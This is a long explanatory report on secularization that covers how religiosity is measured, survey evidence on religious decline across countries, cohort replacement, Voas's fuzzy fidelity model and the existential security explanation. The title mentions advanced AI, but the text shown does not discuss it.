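# Secularization: why dominant belief systems erode, and what advanced AI could change

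## What secularization means and how far it has gone

Secularization is the decline of religion in a society, as fewer people worship, hold religious beliefs or identify with a religion. Two centuries ago nearly everyone in Europe professed a religion. Church attendance there began to fall in the nineteenth century (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, 2025). By 2020 people without a religion were the majority in ten countries and territories, including the Netherlands, Uruguay and New Zealand, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). Surveys by Pew, an American research institute, supply much of the evidence on secularization. Other countries remain almost entirely religious, and in a few, religion has come back after a long decline.

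### Three senses of the word

The term "secularization" comes from church law, where it referred to a monk leaving his monastery to become an ordinary priest. From the Reformation onward, it also referred to worldly rulers seizing church property. *Varieties of Secularization Theories and Their Indispensable Core* (Pollack, 2015) traces this history and the term's modern meanings, which sociologists have often failed to distinguish.

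"Secularization" has three modern uses. The first is what sociologists call differentiation, in which courts, hospitals, universities and markets that once worked under religious direction come to run on their own rules. The second is privatization, in which faith becomes a personal choice and people can't presume that a neighbour or colleague shares theirs. The third is a decline in a population's religious participation, belief and identity, as individuals pray less, attend less, believe less or stop calling themselves religious. From here on, "secularization" means this decline, and the report refers to differentiation and privatization by name.

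These changes need not occur together. England still has an established church, with bishops in the upper house of Parliament, yet Christians had fallen to 49% of the United Kingdom's population by 2020. The United States has barred a national church since 1791, but for most of that time it was the standard example of a modern country full of believers. Some scholars have wanted to apply the word "secularization" only to institutions. The American sociologist Mark Chaves proposed limiting it to the decline of religious authority, which would leave open what individuals believe. Pollack objects that this protects the theory from contrary evidence, since continued widespread belief in God in a supposedly secular country ought to count against it. By contrast, Stolz (2020), in *Secularization theories in the twenty-first century*, considers only individual religiosity, because that is what surveys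 can test.

Secularization theory is also more modest than its reputation suggests. In Pollack's reconstruction, its defenders make two claims, that religion matters less in modern societies than it did in earlier ones and that modernization is the main reason. They do not claim that religion will disappear or that change can go in only one direction.

Critics of the first claim question whether there ever was such an age of faith. Historians have found that medieval and early modern churchgoing was patchy, that the countryside had too few churches for its people, and that many priests knew little more than the Ave Maria. These findings are a good reason not to compare the present with an imagined past of universal devotion. They are weaker evidence against a more modest claim, that in sixteenth-century Europe open unbelief was close to unthinkable and law, learning and political authority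 all rested on religious premises.

A *dominant value system* is a religion, ideology or moral code that nearly everyone in a society professes, fervently or not, and that its institutions take for granted. *Erosion* is the loss of such a system's hold on people's practice, belief or identity, whether or not a rival replaces it.

### How researchers measure religiosity

Surveys mostly rely on four questions: how often people attend services, how important religion is in their lives, what religion (if any) they belong to, and whether they believe in God, an afterlife or something similar. Attendance takes the most time and effort of these, while keeping a religious label takes almost none, which is one reason practice tends to fall first and identity last.

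Countries that are low on one measure of religiosity are usually low on the others, so it makes sense to rank them from more to less religious. Stolz and colleagues took three percentages for each of 111 countries in a Pew dataset: adults who attend services weekly, adults who call religion very important, and adults with a religious affiliation. The single score that best summarized all three captured 88% of the variation. However, the score did not include belief, and within a single country one measure can be much higher than another.

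Survey results also depend on wording. In a 2023 survey, 45% of Americans without a religion said they believed in God, while in another survey 54% said they believed in "God or a universal spirit". Translation is an even harder problem, as surveys in China show. They commonly ask about *zongjiao*, a word for formal religious identity, and by that standard only 10% of China's population had a religion in 2020. Yet Pew Research Center, drawing on Chinese academic surveys from 2016 and 2018, reports that 21% of the country's unaffiliated adults burn incense to worship deities at least a few times a year. China has about two-thirds of the world's unaffiliated people, so any global total depends heavily on how researchers interpret *zongjiao*.

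### Hard cases

Many Danes identify with a religion without practicing it much. Among those aged 40 and over, 79% have a religious affiliation, according to Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world*, but attendance and the importance people place on religion are low at every age. Pew classifies people by how they identify, regardless of what they believe, so a member of the national Lutheran church who thinks there is no God still counts as a Christian. By the definition above, Danish Christianity has eroded a long way in practice but much less in identity. That gap is closing, since the share with a religious affiliation is 26 percentage points lower among Danes under 40 than among older Danes.

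By contrast, most Brazilians without a religion believe in God. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025), a study of 22 countries, found that about 15% of Brazilian adults have no religion and that 92% of those people believe in God, compared with 10% of unaffiliated Swedes. This means that about 14% of all Brazilian adults believe in God but have no religion, while only about 1% have neither a religion nor a belief in God. In Mexico, a fifth of adults are unaffiliated, but only 2% of all adults both lack a religion and reject God, an afterlife and anything "spiritual beyond the natural world", compared with 28% in Sweden.

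Disbelief is only one reason people give up a religious affiliation. When Pew asked unaffiliated Americans what had weighed heavily with them, 47% named a dislike of religious organizations, 32% not believing in God or a higher power, and 30% bad experiences with religious people. A fall in affiliation is therefore good evidence that churches have lost members, but weak evidence about belief unless surveys also ask about belief directly.

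Alternative spirituality, such as energy healing, astrology and some kinds of meditation, raises the question of whether religion has declined or only changed form. Some sociologists, going back to Thomas Luckmann in the 1960s, have argued that religion in Western Europe only changed form, and that researchers miss this because they equate religion with church. The criticism has some force, and Pollack, who defends secularization theory, accepts that a definition confined to institutions is too narrow. But if spirituality were replacing church religion, it should be growing roughly as the churches empty, and Stolz said in an interview with Anguelova, in *great religious decline*, that holistic spirituality in Europe and the United States is barely holding steady. It may be a mild religiosity that the next generation drops, though Stolz left that as an open question in 2020. The dispute matters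 less for the fate of a dominant value system, because a country whose people had all replaced their creed with alternative spirituality would still have lost the creed.

### When a secular creed erodes

The definition of erosion also applies to political ideologies and moral codes, and the four survey questions carry over with little change. In a society where nearly everyone professes belief in equal human rights, erosion would mean that fewer people make the sacrifices it requires, such as defending an unpopular minority at some risk to themselves, that fewer rank the creed high among their concerns, that fewer describe themselves as its supporters, or that fewer think its central claims are true. Schools and courts might then stop treating those claims as settled, which would be the counterpart of differentiation.

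A lost election or a single repealed law does not show that a belief system has eroded, because people can change a policy while sharing the values behind it. Hypocrisy does not show erosion either, since it was common in medieval Christendom. Two situations are harder to judge. In one, the state rewards or compels outward signs of belief, so high attendance at meetings is little evidence of conviction. In the other, people keep the name of a creed while its content changes, as when a church that once taught eternal damnation for outsiders comes to teach that there are many roads to God. Affiliation figures would not register this change. Whether it counts as erosion depends on which beliefs are considered essential, and adherents usually disagree about this.

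### The scale of the decline

The best recent figures on affiliation come from Pew's comparison of 2010 with 2020, which draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers from 201 countries and territories. The share of people with a religion fell by at least five percentage points in 35 countries, while the unaffiliated share did not fall by that much in any country. Pew used a five-point threshold because national sources differ too much for ordinary tests of statistical significance.

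| Country | Rise in the unaffiliated share, 2010–2020 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Australia | 17 |
| Chile | 17 |
| Uruguay | 16 |
| United States | 13 |

These are large changes for ten years. In the United States, the religiously unaffiliated rose from 16.5% to 29.7% of the population, though surveys since 2020 suggest a pause. Most of the 35 countries are European and once had large Christian majorities, and none is in the Middle East or North Africa. Christians lost their majority in Britain, France, Australia and Uruguay.

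As Brazil and Sweden suggest, equal figures can reflect different changes. Australia and Chile both moved by 17 points, but 18% of Australians without a religion believe in God, compared with 69% of Chileans without one. These percentages are an imperfect guide to those who left during the decade, because they also include people who left long ago or never had a religion. Even so, Australia appears to have lost a good deal of belief along with affiliation, while the break in Chile seems to have been more with the Catholic Church as an organization.

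People leaving their childhood religion account for most of the growth in the number of people with no religion. Pew Research Center compared the childhood and current religion of adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories. For every person who was raised without a religion and later joined one, 3.2 were raised in a religion and now have none.

### Why the world may still become more religious

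The global change is tiny by comparison. The share of humanity with a religion fell from 76.7% to 75.8% over the decade, and it will probably rise again. Newsweek's *Map shows where Muslims may outnumber Christians by 2070* (2026) reports Pew projections from November 2026 in which the religiously unaffiliated fall from 24.2% of the world in 2020 to 17% in 2070. In the same projections, the unaffiliated share of the United States rises to 41.3%.

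The religious share of the world's population can rise even while individual countries secularize, if the more religious countries grow faster. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each. In one, the religious share drops from 50% to 40% and the population stays level. In the other, the share drops from 95% to 93% and the population doubles. The religious share of the two together rises from 72.5% to about 75%, because the more religious country now has twice as many people as the other. Actual birth rates differ in a similar way. Muslim women averaged 3.1 children and Christian women 2.5 in 2020–2025, against 1.6 for everyone else, according to ABC News' *Muslims are projected to outnumber Christians by 2035* (2026). Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions Data Explorer* attributes the coming fall in the number of unaffiliated people mostly to China's shrinking population.

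How long this can last depends on whether today's religious countries also secularize. The University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* summarizes the view of Stolz and colleagues that global religiosity may rise in the short to medium term, then fall in the long run if the pattern they found continues. Whether it will continue is uncertain, since no African country has yet come near the middle of the process. Pew's projections are of affiliation, so a growing population could raise the number of people with a religion even while young adults in the same places attend worship less than their parents do.

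Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. In an earlier projection, reprinted in WWRN's *Why people with no religion are projected to decline*, Pew also expected the unaffiliated share of the world's population to fall between 2010 and 2050. Instead, it rose by nearly a percentage point in the first ten years, because departures from Christianity more than offset the effect of the unaffiliated being older and having fewer children. Such departures are much harder to forecast than births. Still, one decade is too short to refute a forty-year projection, and Pew has since changed how it counts religion in China.

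### Sixty years of argument

Stolz divides the modern debate into three periods. In the first, from about 1960 to 1985, most sociologists of religion accepted that modernization weakens religion and argued mainly about how it does so. The leading figures, Peter Berger, Bryan Wilson and David Martin, worked largely in the manner of Max Weber and Émile Durkheim, using broad concepts and little statistical testing.

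From about 1985 to 2000, scholars attacked secularization theory on two grounds. Drawing on economics, Rodney Stark, Roger Finke and Laurence Iannaccone cited the crowded churches of the United States to argue that competition keeps religion vigorous. Grace Davie and Danièle Hervieu-Léger argued that Europeans had become more individual in their religion without becoming less religious. Berger, once a supporter of the theory, rejected it and began to write about "desecularization".

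Since then, researchers have gained survey data covering longer periods and better ways of telling cause from coincidence, such as comparing people who left school just before and just after a change in the compulsory leaving age. Stolz, who took part in the old dispute, believes this work has moved the field beyond it, mostly in favour of the original theory. As late as 2015, Pollack, who is on the same side, complained that rejecting secularization theory had itself become the dominant narrative in the social sciences.

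Researchers still debate several explanations for secularization. The security explanation is that people who can take their survival for granted, a condition known as existential security, feel less need for what religion offers. A second explanation is that pluralism, the presence of several religions or worldviews in one population, makes any belief seem less self-evident because people have daily contact with others who believe otherwise. The religious-market model predicts the opposite, that diversity should help religion while monopoly and regulation should depress it, because religious activity depends mainly on competition among suppliers. Research on upbringing places the change between generations, with parents passing on a little less religion than they received. Governments have also promoted some creeds and persecuted others, at times forcefully enough to override all the other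 factors.

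## How religion declines from one generation to the next

Repeated surveys in Western countries show that each generation stays, on average, about as religious as it was in early adulthood. Religion declines mainly because the people who die were raised more religiously than the young adults who replace them. Researchers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years.

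### Age, period and cohort

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, as when people return to church once they have children. A period effect is a change among people of all ages at about the same time, caused by, for example, a war or a shift in public mood. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, usually because they grew up differently. If young people skip church because of their age, they will attend when they are older, but if they skip it because of their cohort, attendance will keep falling for decades as older generations die, even if nothing else changes.

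A single survey cannot separate these effects, because age always equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Repeated surveys help, but some ambiguity remains. If changes in society made everyone less religious while ageing made them more religious, the two effects could cancel out in each person and look exactly like a cohort effect. No statistical technique removes this problem, so researchers have to add assumptions, and their answers have varied with them. In 2010, the sociologist Philip Schwadel found no substantial cohort differences in American churchgoing. A year later, using another method, he attributed its decline mostly to differences between cohorts.

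Voas and Chaves (2015), in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?*, used simpler methods and longer runs of data, up to four decades of censuses and surveys from five English-speaking countries. They left out immigrants (in Britain, non-white respondents) so that new arrivals would not distort the comparison. For each measure, they estimated how religiosity varied with survey year and birth year. In Britain, the share of people with a religion fell by about 0.83 percentage points with each later year of birth. The average adult surveyed in 2013 was born 25.8 years later than the average adult surveyed in 1983, so cohort replacement alone should have cut affiliation by about 21 points, close to the actual fall of 20.

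| Country and measure | Period | Observed change (points) | From cohort replacement | From change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, affiliation | 1983–2013 | −20.2 | −21.3 | +1.2 |
| Britain, monthly attendance | 1983–2013 | −7.0 | −8.2 | +0.5 |
| Australia, affiliation | 1971–2011 | −17.3 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| Canada, affiliation | 1985–2012 | −13.8 | −8.5 | −6.3 |
| New Zealand, affiliation | 1986–2013 | −27.8 | −14.9 | −13.4 |
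| United States, strong affiliation | 1974–2014 | −5.6 | −18.1 | +12.3 |
| United States, monthly attendance | 1973–2014 | −9.3 | −14.7 | +4.9 |

The last two columns do not add up exactly to the observed change, because the method approximates each trend with a straight line.

Cohort replacement accounts for the whole decline in Britain and about three-quarters of it in Australia. In New Zealand it accounts for only a little over half, so many adults there dropped a religion they had held. In the United States, strong affiliation rose by roughly ten points within every cohort between about 1978 and 1988, and this revival partly hid the decline between generations. After 1988, cohort replacement accounts for nearly all of the fall in American attendance.

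Voas and Chaves think it very unlikely that ageing and a general decline are cancelling each other out, since the two would have to stay in balance for decades and in several countries at once. Ageing should also produce bumps in the curves at the usual ages for marriage, having children and retirement, but the British curves have none. In Germany, however, Daniel Lois used surveys from 1980 to 2008 and found that people become more likely to belong to a church as they age, and that West Germans also start to attend more often. A flat line for a German cohort could therefore hide some decline that ageing had offset, although membership in the whole population still fell.

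Cohort replacement is compatible with large numbers of people leaving their childhood religion, because many of them leave young. Voas and Chaves counted adults only from age 20, since religious identity often settles around then. Someone raised Catholic who left the religion at 17 therefore appears in their figures as a member of a less religious cohort, not as an adult who lost faith.

Upbringing is the most likely source of the differences between cohorts. In a review of two decades of research, Stolz reports that it is the best predictor of how religious an adult will be, though the religiosity of the country also matters a great deal. Among Americans born before 1935, 72% recalled attending services nearly every week at age 11 or 12, compared with 58% of those born since 1965. Their parents' attendance fell by less, from 61% to 56% for mothers and from 48% to 41% for fathers. Some parents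 who still went to church apparently no longer took their children. Stolz suggests that modern parenting gives children more freedom to refuse, and cites a mother who wanted her children to attend confirmation class but let them go dancing or swimming instead.

### Religious, fuzzy and secular

David Voas, a British social scientist, built these findings into a general model called the secular transition. He took the idea from the demographic transition, in which countries move from high to low birth and death rates at different dates but in much the same way. In *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe* (2009), he used a 2002–03 survey of 21 European countries to sort people into three groups.

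Voas classed people as religious if they rated their religiosity at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and either attended services at least monthly or rated religion's importance in their lives at 6 or higher. He classed people as secular if they rated both at 2 or lower, and attended services and prayed only at major holidays, if at all. Everyone else, about half of Europe, had what he called "fuzzy fidelity", a casual loyalty to tradition. On average across the countries, 62% of this middle group said they belonged to a religion, but only 19% rated religion's importance in their lives above the middle of the scale.

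Scholars disagree about what this middle group represents. Some see people who will stay interested in religion outside the churches, or who would join a church that suited them. Voas argues that the group is a stage in the move from religious to secular. In Greece and Italy, which were among the most religious countries surveyed, it made up a larger share of younger cohorts than of older ones. In Sweden and the Czech Republic, which were among the least religious, it made up a slightly smaller share of younger cohorts. Both patterns would appear if the group grew and then shrank in every country, but started growing at different dates.

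Voas's curve starts with a population that is 95% religious, 4% fuzzy and 1% secular, and covers 200 years. The religious share falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The secular share rises in a similar pattern but slightly more slowly, and the fuzzy share is the remainder. Voas had about 60 years of birth cohorts for each country and placed each country's data where they fitted the curve best. On this curve, Greece is about 150 years behind the Czech Republic.

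This procedure gives the model some flexibility, since a short stretch of gentle decline will match a long curve somewhere, but all three shares have to match at the same position. Most countries met this requirement, although France and Denmark fitted poorly, and Ireland and Spain were changing faster than the curve. Stolz regards *The Surprising Predictable Decline of Religion in the United States* (Brauer, 2018) as the most important independent test, and reports that the United States followed the curve almost exactly, in a position between Austria and Finland. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity*, which simulated the model and compared the results with nine rounds of European surveys, also found that a cohort effect from weaker transmission explained the decline best.

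### A worked example

In a hypothetical population, 80% of religious parents' children are religious and 20% are fuzzy. Of fuzzy parents' children, 70% are fuzzy and 30% are secular. All of secular parents' children are secular. Every family has the same number of children, both parents belong to the same group, and nobody changes group as an adult.

If a population starts out wholly religious, its children, generation one, are 80% religious and 20% fuzzy. In generation two, the religious share is 80% of 80%, or 64%. The fuzzy share is 20% of 80% plus 70% of 20%, or 30%, and the remaining 6% are secular.

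| Generation | Religious | Fuzzy | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| 4 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 5 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| 6 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| 7 | 21% | 25% | 54% |

The fuzzy share peaks near 34% in generations three and four. The secular share passes half in generation seven, after about 200 years if a generation lasts a little under 30 years. A dominant value system could thus lose nearly four-fifths of its committed adherents even if no adult changed their mind and parents never became worse at passing it on.

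The result is sensitive to how many of their children committed parents keep religious. If they lost 10% to the fuzzy group instead of 20%, the secular share would pass half more than a century later, in generation eleven. The fuzzy share peaks at 34%, well below the half that Voas found in Europe. Swapping the two rates of loss, so that religious parents lose 30% and fuzzy parents 20%, raises the peak to about 51% and leaves the secular share in every generation the same.

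The least realistic assumption is that nobody moves from secular to religious. If even a few children of secular parents became religious in each generation, the religious share would level off instead of shrinking towards zero. The decline would also slow if religious parents had more children than secular parents.

### Participation, importance, belonging

Voas's model treats religiosity as a single quantity, but the gap between young and old appears in different measures in different countries. In the Netherlands it appears only in affiliation, in Portugal it appears in attendance, importance and affiliation, and in Tanzania it appears in none of them. In August 2025, Stolz and colleagues tried to explain this using their Pew dataset, which covers 111 countries surveyed between 2008 and 2023. They proposed that successive generations drop the parts of religion that take the most effort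 first. Participation in worship declines first, then the importance people place on religion, and finally belonging, or religious affiliation.

The study compared adults under 40 with those aged 40 and over in each country. If the proposal is right, the age gap should be mainly in attendance in the most religious countries, in attendance, the importance of religion and affiliation in moderately religious countries, and mainly in affiliation in the most secular countries. The results fit this pattern. Pew Research Center reports that in Senegal 78% of older adults attend services weekly and the share is 14 points lower among younger adults, but nearly everyone in both groups is a Muslim who considers religion very important. In Denmark, by contrast, the gap is mostly in affiliation.

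The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure for each age group. Leaving out the control variables, the formula is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − b)))

where s is the country's score for secularity, a sets how steeply the curve falls, and b is the midpoint, the score at which the share drops through 50%. A lower midpoint means that the measure falls below half while the country is still fairly religious.

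| Measure | Midpoint, aged 40 and over | Midpoint, under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Attends weekly | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| Calls religion very important | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Has a religious affiliation | 1.01 | 0.81 |

The younger group has the lower midpoint on every measure, and within each group the midpoints come in the predicted order. Attendance and importance decline fairly close together, but affiliation declines much later.

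The researchers obtained substantially the same results when they tried other cut-offs for attendance and importance. This is some evidence that the order doesn't arise merely because attending every week is a stricter test than having any affiliation. They also found the same order, with similar distances between the midpoints, in 58 countries from a separate pair of projects, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

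The evidence is weakest for countries where religious decline should be just beginning. In Africa, the midpoints for attendance and importance came in the predicted order, but the differences between younger and older adults were not statistically significant. Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali have very small or even reversed age gaps, which Stolz and colleagues take to mean that these countries have yet to enter the transition. That may be correct, but it also means that a very religious country with no age gap can never count as evidence against the model. Muslim-majority countries do have significant gaps in attendance and importance, but none has reached the third step.

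In Vietnam, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and to a lesser degree in the United States, young adults are, compared with their elders, less religious than the curves predict. Israel and the Orthodox and Muslim countries of the former communist bloc do not fit the pattern at all.

### Forty years of data for a 250-year process

Comparing countries at one time shows a sequence only if today's religious countries will later resemble today's secular ones. Stolz and colleagues therefore also followed 17 countries that had taken part in at least five rounds of the values surveys between 1981 and 2022. Since no country had more than about 40 years of data, they placed each one on a common timeline by how religious it was and assumed they all moved along it at the same average speed. They then chose the timeline length that best joined the 17 short segments into S-shaped curves. The best fit implied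 a transition lasting nearly 250 years, somewhat longer than Voas's 200.

Participation in religion again declined first, then its importance to people, then affiliation. Argentina and Australia fitted this pattern almost perfectly, while South Africa became more religious on all three measures. Changes in affiliation fitted the pattern worst.

The estimate of 250 years deserves much less confidence than the order. It depends on decline continuing at a constant pace for more than two centuries, with no war, nationalist movement or change of state policy diverting a country from the path. The paper describes its short time span as arguably its most important limitation, and says that the assumption of a shared path could prove wrong. That assumption clearly failed in East Germany, where religion collapsed within a few decades under communist rule, as Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020) found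 by comparing it with West Germany.

The cross-country comparison also assumes that differences between age groups reflect when people were born rather than how old they are. Stolz and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is weaker outside the West. Still, ageing would be a strange explanation, because it would require people in very religious countries to attend services more as they grow older, and people in very secular countries to acquire a religious label without attending more.

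In Religion News Service's *Religion is declining worldwide in a predictable sequence, study argues* (2025), the Cornell professor Landon Schnabel praised the three-step model as a guide to recent trends but compared religious life to a pendulum that swings between institutions and individuals. The same 40 years of decline could be part of one swing. But European churchgoing has been falling since the nineteenth century, so the swing would have to be very long.

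### Why parents' practice might matter

Stolz and colleagues use an idea from evolutionary anthropology, the credibility-enhancing display, to explain why a fall in churchgoing in one generation should weaken belief in the next. Such a display is a sacrifice that shows others a person means what they profess. The theory holds that people are more likely to adopt a belief when those who teach it also act on it in ways that would be hard to fake. These acts should matter especially in religion, because children cannot check whether God exists but can see whether their parents give up every Sunday morning for church. Parents who stop attending may go on teaching the same doctrines, but their children have less reason to think the doctrines matter.

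The evidence for this is indirect. Attendance falls before the importance people place on religion, upbringing predicts adult religiosity, and American parents attended less as the decline went on. But the 2025 study did not measure displays or test their effect on children. A simpler explanation, that people first drop whatever takes the most time, predicts the same order. Churchgoing parents also give their children religious friends and a congregation, which could matter more than the parents' example of sacrifice. A better test would compare families who teach the same beliefs and have the same religious surroundings but differ in how much they practise.

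If the theory is right, it applies to any creed whose central claims are hard to verify. Teaching such a creed in schools would do little to preserve it once the adults around the children stopped making sacrifices for it.

### The break of the 1960s

Voas's model implies slow, continuous decline, but many historians of the period describe a much more abrupt one. Callum Brown argues that no period matters more to the history of religious decline than the 1960s, because the change was large and sudden and happened in nearly all of western Europe at about the same time. Earlier declines had happened at different times in different countries.

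The model explains the speed of the decline better than its timing. If countries differ mainly in when their decline began, they were at different points on the curve in 1965, and nothing in the model would make them all drop at the same time. A shock common to all of them would explain the simultaneous drop.

Cohort replacement does not rule out a sudden upheaval, because one that mainly affected teenagers would also appear in later surveys as a difference between cohorts. There are signs that this happened. In Britain, affiliation fell most from one cohort to the next among people born in the early decades after the Second World War. In Australia, the largest fall before recent decades came with people born between 1947 and 1956, who entered adolescence around the 1960s. In Canada, differences in affiliation between cohorts were modest until the generation born after the war.

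Other evidence suggests that the decline began before the 1960s. Voas and Chaves found that strong religious affiliation in the United States fell with each successive cohort in their data, starting with people born more than a century ago. Their survey began in 1972, so they had to infer that the differences between older cohorts existed before the 1960s. In Europe, churchgoing had long been declining, but Stolz and colleagues date the start of the fall in religious belonging to the 1960s. A historian who looked mainly at whether people called themselves Christian would therefore see a more sudden change than one who counted churchgoers.

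For Catholics, at least part of the break was caused by the Second Vatican Council, which reformed Catholic worship and teaching between 1962 and 1965. *Looking Backward* (Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone, 2025) used survey questions about past attendance to reconstruct churchgoing in 66 countries back to the 1920s, and found that the council set off a worldwide fall in Catholic attendance relative to other denominations. The study compared mostly Catholic countries with others, and people who had Catholic parents with those who did not, and the trends showed nothing distinctive before 1965, according to Harvard (2025). The council can hardly explain the decline in Protestant Britain, however.

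A long generational decline that sped up in the 1960s seems to fit the evidence better than either account alone. Stolz raised this possibility in 2020 but left it open. If it is right, cohort replacement usually sets the pace of decline, but a few years of upheaval can still shift a whole generation.

### What starts the transition

In Voas's model, countries differ chiefly in when their decline begins, but the model does not explain what begins it. Stolz and colleagues write that a country enters the transition at "a certain threshold of modernization", but they do not give the threshold. They deliberately left measures of development out of their analysis because they were describing the decline, not explaining it. In practice, researchers work out a country's starting date from how secular it is now, so they cannot say when a country that has not started will do so. Sub-Saharan Africa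 was the only region where attendance rose between 1920 and 2010, and the model cannot be used to predict when decline should begin there.

Critics also object to the idea that all countries follow the same path, with Europe ahead. The sociologist François Gauthier called the model "evolutionist" and "Western-centric". Stolz (2020), in *Secularization research and its competitors*, replied that a testable theory should be judged on the evidence, whatever ideology people suspect behind it. That is a fair answer to the charge of ideology, but it requires evidence from outside the West, where data are scarcest. Researchers' own beliefs may also affect how they interpret the evidence. Rainero, Stolz and Luijkx (2026), in *The Faith Factor*, found that religious scholars report less support for secularization theory than secular scholars do, and that differences in method or quality did not explain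 the gap.

Voas told Religion News Service that religion is clearly declining but that the reason is much less clear.

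## Rising security as an explanation

One explanation is that religion declined because life became safer. Max Weber made an early form of this argument, writing that religion compensates people who are badly off, and sociologists still defended versions of it in the 1960s. It then went out of fashion until 2004, when the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart revived it in *Sacred and Secular*, which compared surveys from rich and poor countries.

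### From danger to demand for religion

Norris and Inglehart (2006), in *Sellers or Buyers in Religious Markets?*, an essay adapted from the book, set out the argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whose survival is uncertain need reassurance.
2. Religion reassures them, for instance by promising that a higher power will protect them or that their suffering has a meaning.
3. Economic development reduces the danger, through better food and medicine and eventually a welfare state, until most people have existential security and can take their survival for granted.
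4. Demand for religion therefore falls as countries develop.

The danger can be personal, such as illness or unemployment, or it can threaten a whole community, such as war. Norris and Inglehart put most weight on the conditions in which people grow up, so their theory does not require adults to lose their faith as they get richer. They also call secularization a tendency, with exceptions such as Osama bin Laden, who was very rich and fanatically religious.

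The United States is a problem for the theory because it is unusually religious for a rich country. Norris and Inglehart argue that many Americans are less secure than their country's wealth suggests, because they can lose their jobs or medical cover more easily than Europeans can. Among rich countries, they found that income inequality predicted how often people prayed and attended services, but level of development did not. The correlations with inequality were .61 for prayer and .50 for attendance across 18 countries. Within the United States, 66% of the poorest income group prayed daily, compared with 47% of the richest. These figures fit the theory, but 18 countries is a small sample, and rich countries such as the United States and Sweden differ in many ways besides inequality.

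In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart argued that security also leads to secularization by changing norms about family and reproduction. Where many children die, a society needs high birth rates to maintain its numbers. The major religions supported norms that kept births high, by condemning divorce, abortion, contraception and homosexuality and by steering women towards motherhood. Once most children survived, societies no longer needed these norms, and younger generations came to prefer individual choice. Churches that kept defending the old norms then lost people who rejected them. Inglehart expected this change to be slow at first, because most people keep the norms they grew up with, and then to speed up once most people supported the new norms and pressure to conform favoured them.

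This revision helps explain the timing of religious decline in the United States. Affiliation fell quickly in the 2010s, when life there was not becoming noticeably safer. The original theory does not explain this well, but a tipping point in norms could produce a sudden fall long after the gains in safety that led to it. The order of cause and effect is uncertain, however, since people who leave a church for other reasons may become more liberal about sex and family afterwards.

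### Four ways to test the theory

*Rising Security and Religious Decline* (Molteni, 2024) reviews the evidence by separating four questions that researchers had often treated as one. The questions differ in whether they concern a country's insecurity or a person's, and in whether researchers compare different cases at one time or follow the same cases over time.

| | Compared at one time | Followed over time |
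|---|---|---|
| Countries | Are safer countries less religious? Yes, by a wide margin | Does a country become less religious as it gets safer? Results conflict |
| Individuals | Are insecure people more religious than secure people? Slightly | Do people become more religious when their own lives get worse? Rarely |

The theory is meant to explain a change, so the right-hand column matters more than the left. Most of the evidence that made the theory popular belongs in the top left.

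### Safer countries and entangled measures

The standard measure of development is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Countries that score lower on it tend to be more religious. Agrarian countries such as Chad and Bangladesh are more religious than industrial ones such as Argentina, which are more religious than rich service economies such as Denmark. In *Religiousness, Existential Insecurity and Religious Culture*, Höllinger and Muckenhuber (2018) used a 2010 to 2014 round of the World Values Survey, which also asked people about hardships such as having had no money for food. Stolz reports that they found a correlation of .66 between development and religiosity, with more developed countries being less religious. The square of that correlation is .44, so differences in development could account for a little under half of the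 variation in religiosity between countries.

That is a strong relationship by the standards of social science, and other datasets show it too. However, it depends on comparing very different countries. The link with development is stronger among poor countries than among rich ones, and several studies found that it weakened or disappeared when they compared similar countries, such as those in Europe. Development helps explain why Rwanda is more religious than Sweden, but it does little to explain why Italy is more religious than France.

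It is also unclear which aspect of development matters. Rich countries have higher life expectancy, more schooling, larger cities, higher literacy and more mass media than poor ones, and religiosity is lower where any of these is high. To separate the effects of safety and schooling, researchers would need many countries where people are safe but poorly educated, or well educated but in constant danger, and such countries are rare. Molteni notes that many researchers had to drop some of their country-level measures because they overlapped so much. The Human Development Index makes the problem worse because schooling is one of its components. The correlation of .66 would therefore support the security theory and the rival theory, that education weakens religion, about equally well.

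Norris and Inglehart accepted that measures such as national income were too crude. In *Are High Levels of Existential Security Conducive to Secularization?* they answered their critics with more direct evidence, including a 2007 Gallup poll of 132 countries that measured the poverty people had experienced. This is a better measure of insecurity than average income, but it doesn't separate the effect of insecurity from that of education, because people who have experienced severe poverty have usually had less schooling.

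Causation might also run the other way. Weber argued that Protestantism encouraged capitalism, and later scholars have argued that religious traditions shaped European welfare states. If so, some of the correlation reflects religion's effect on economies. A comparison made at a single time cannot separate that effect from the effect of security on religion.

### When the same country becomes safer

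Following countries over time helps rule out some other explanations. Suppose country A has always had generous welfare and empty churches, while country B has always had meagre welfare and full ones. The two countries differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the difference in attendance. If B then expands its welfare system and its churches start to empty, its old traditions are a less likely explanation, because B already had them when its churches were full.

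Such studies have produced conflicting results. The study most favourable to the theory, by Erik van Ingen and Nienke Moor, followed 51 mostly Western countries between 1970 and 2009 and found that church attendance fell as incomes and life expectancy rose. But changes in welfare spending and inequality had no significant effect, and the growth of higher education predicted the decline better than any measure of security. Jochen Hirschle found that lower attendance accompanied economic growth in Europe, but that growth had no effect on religious values. Molteni had earlier found that development, inequality and life expectancy explained differences between countries, but that changes in them did not explain changes within countries.

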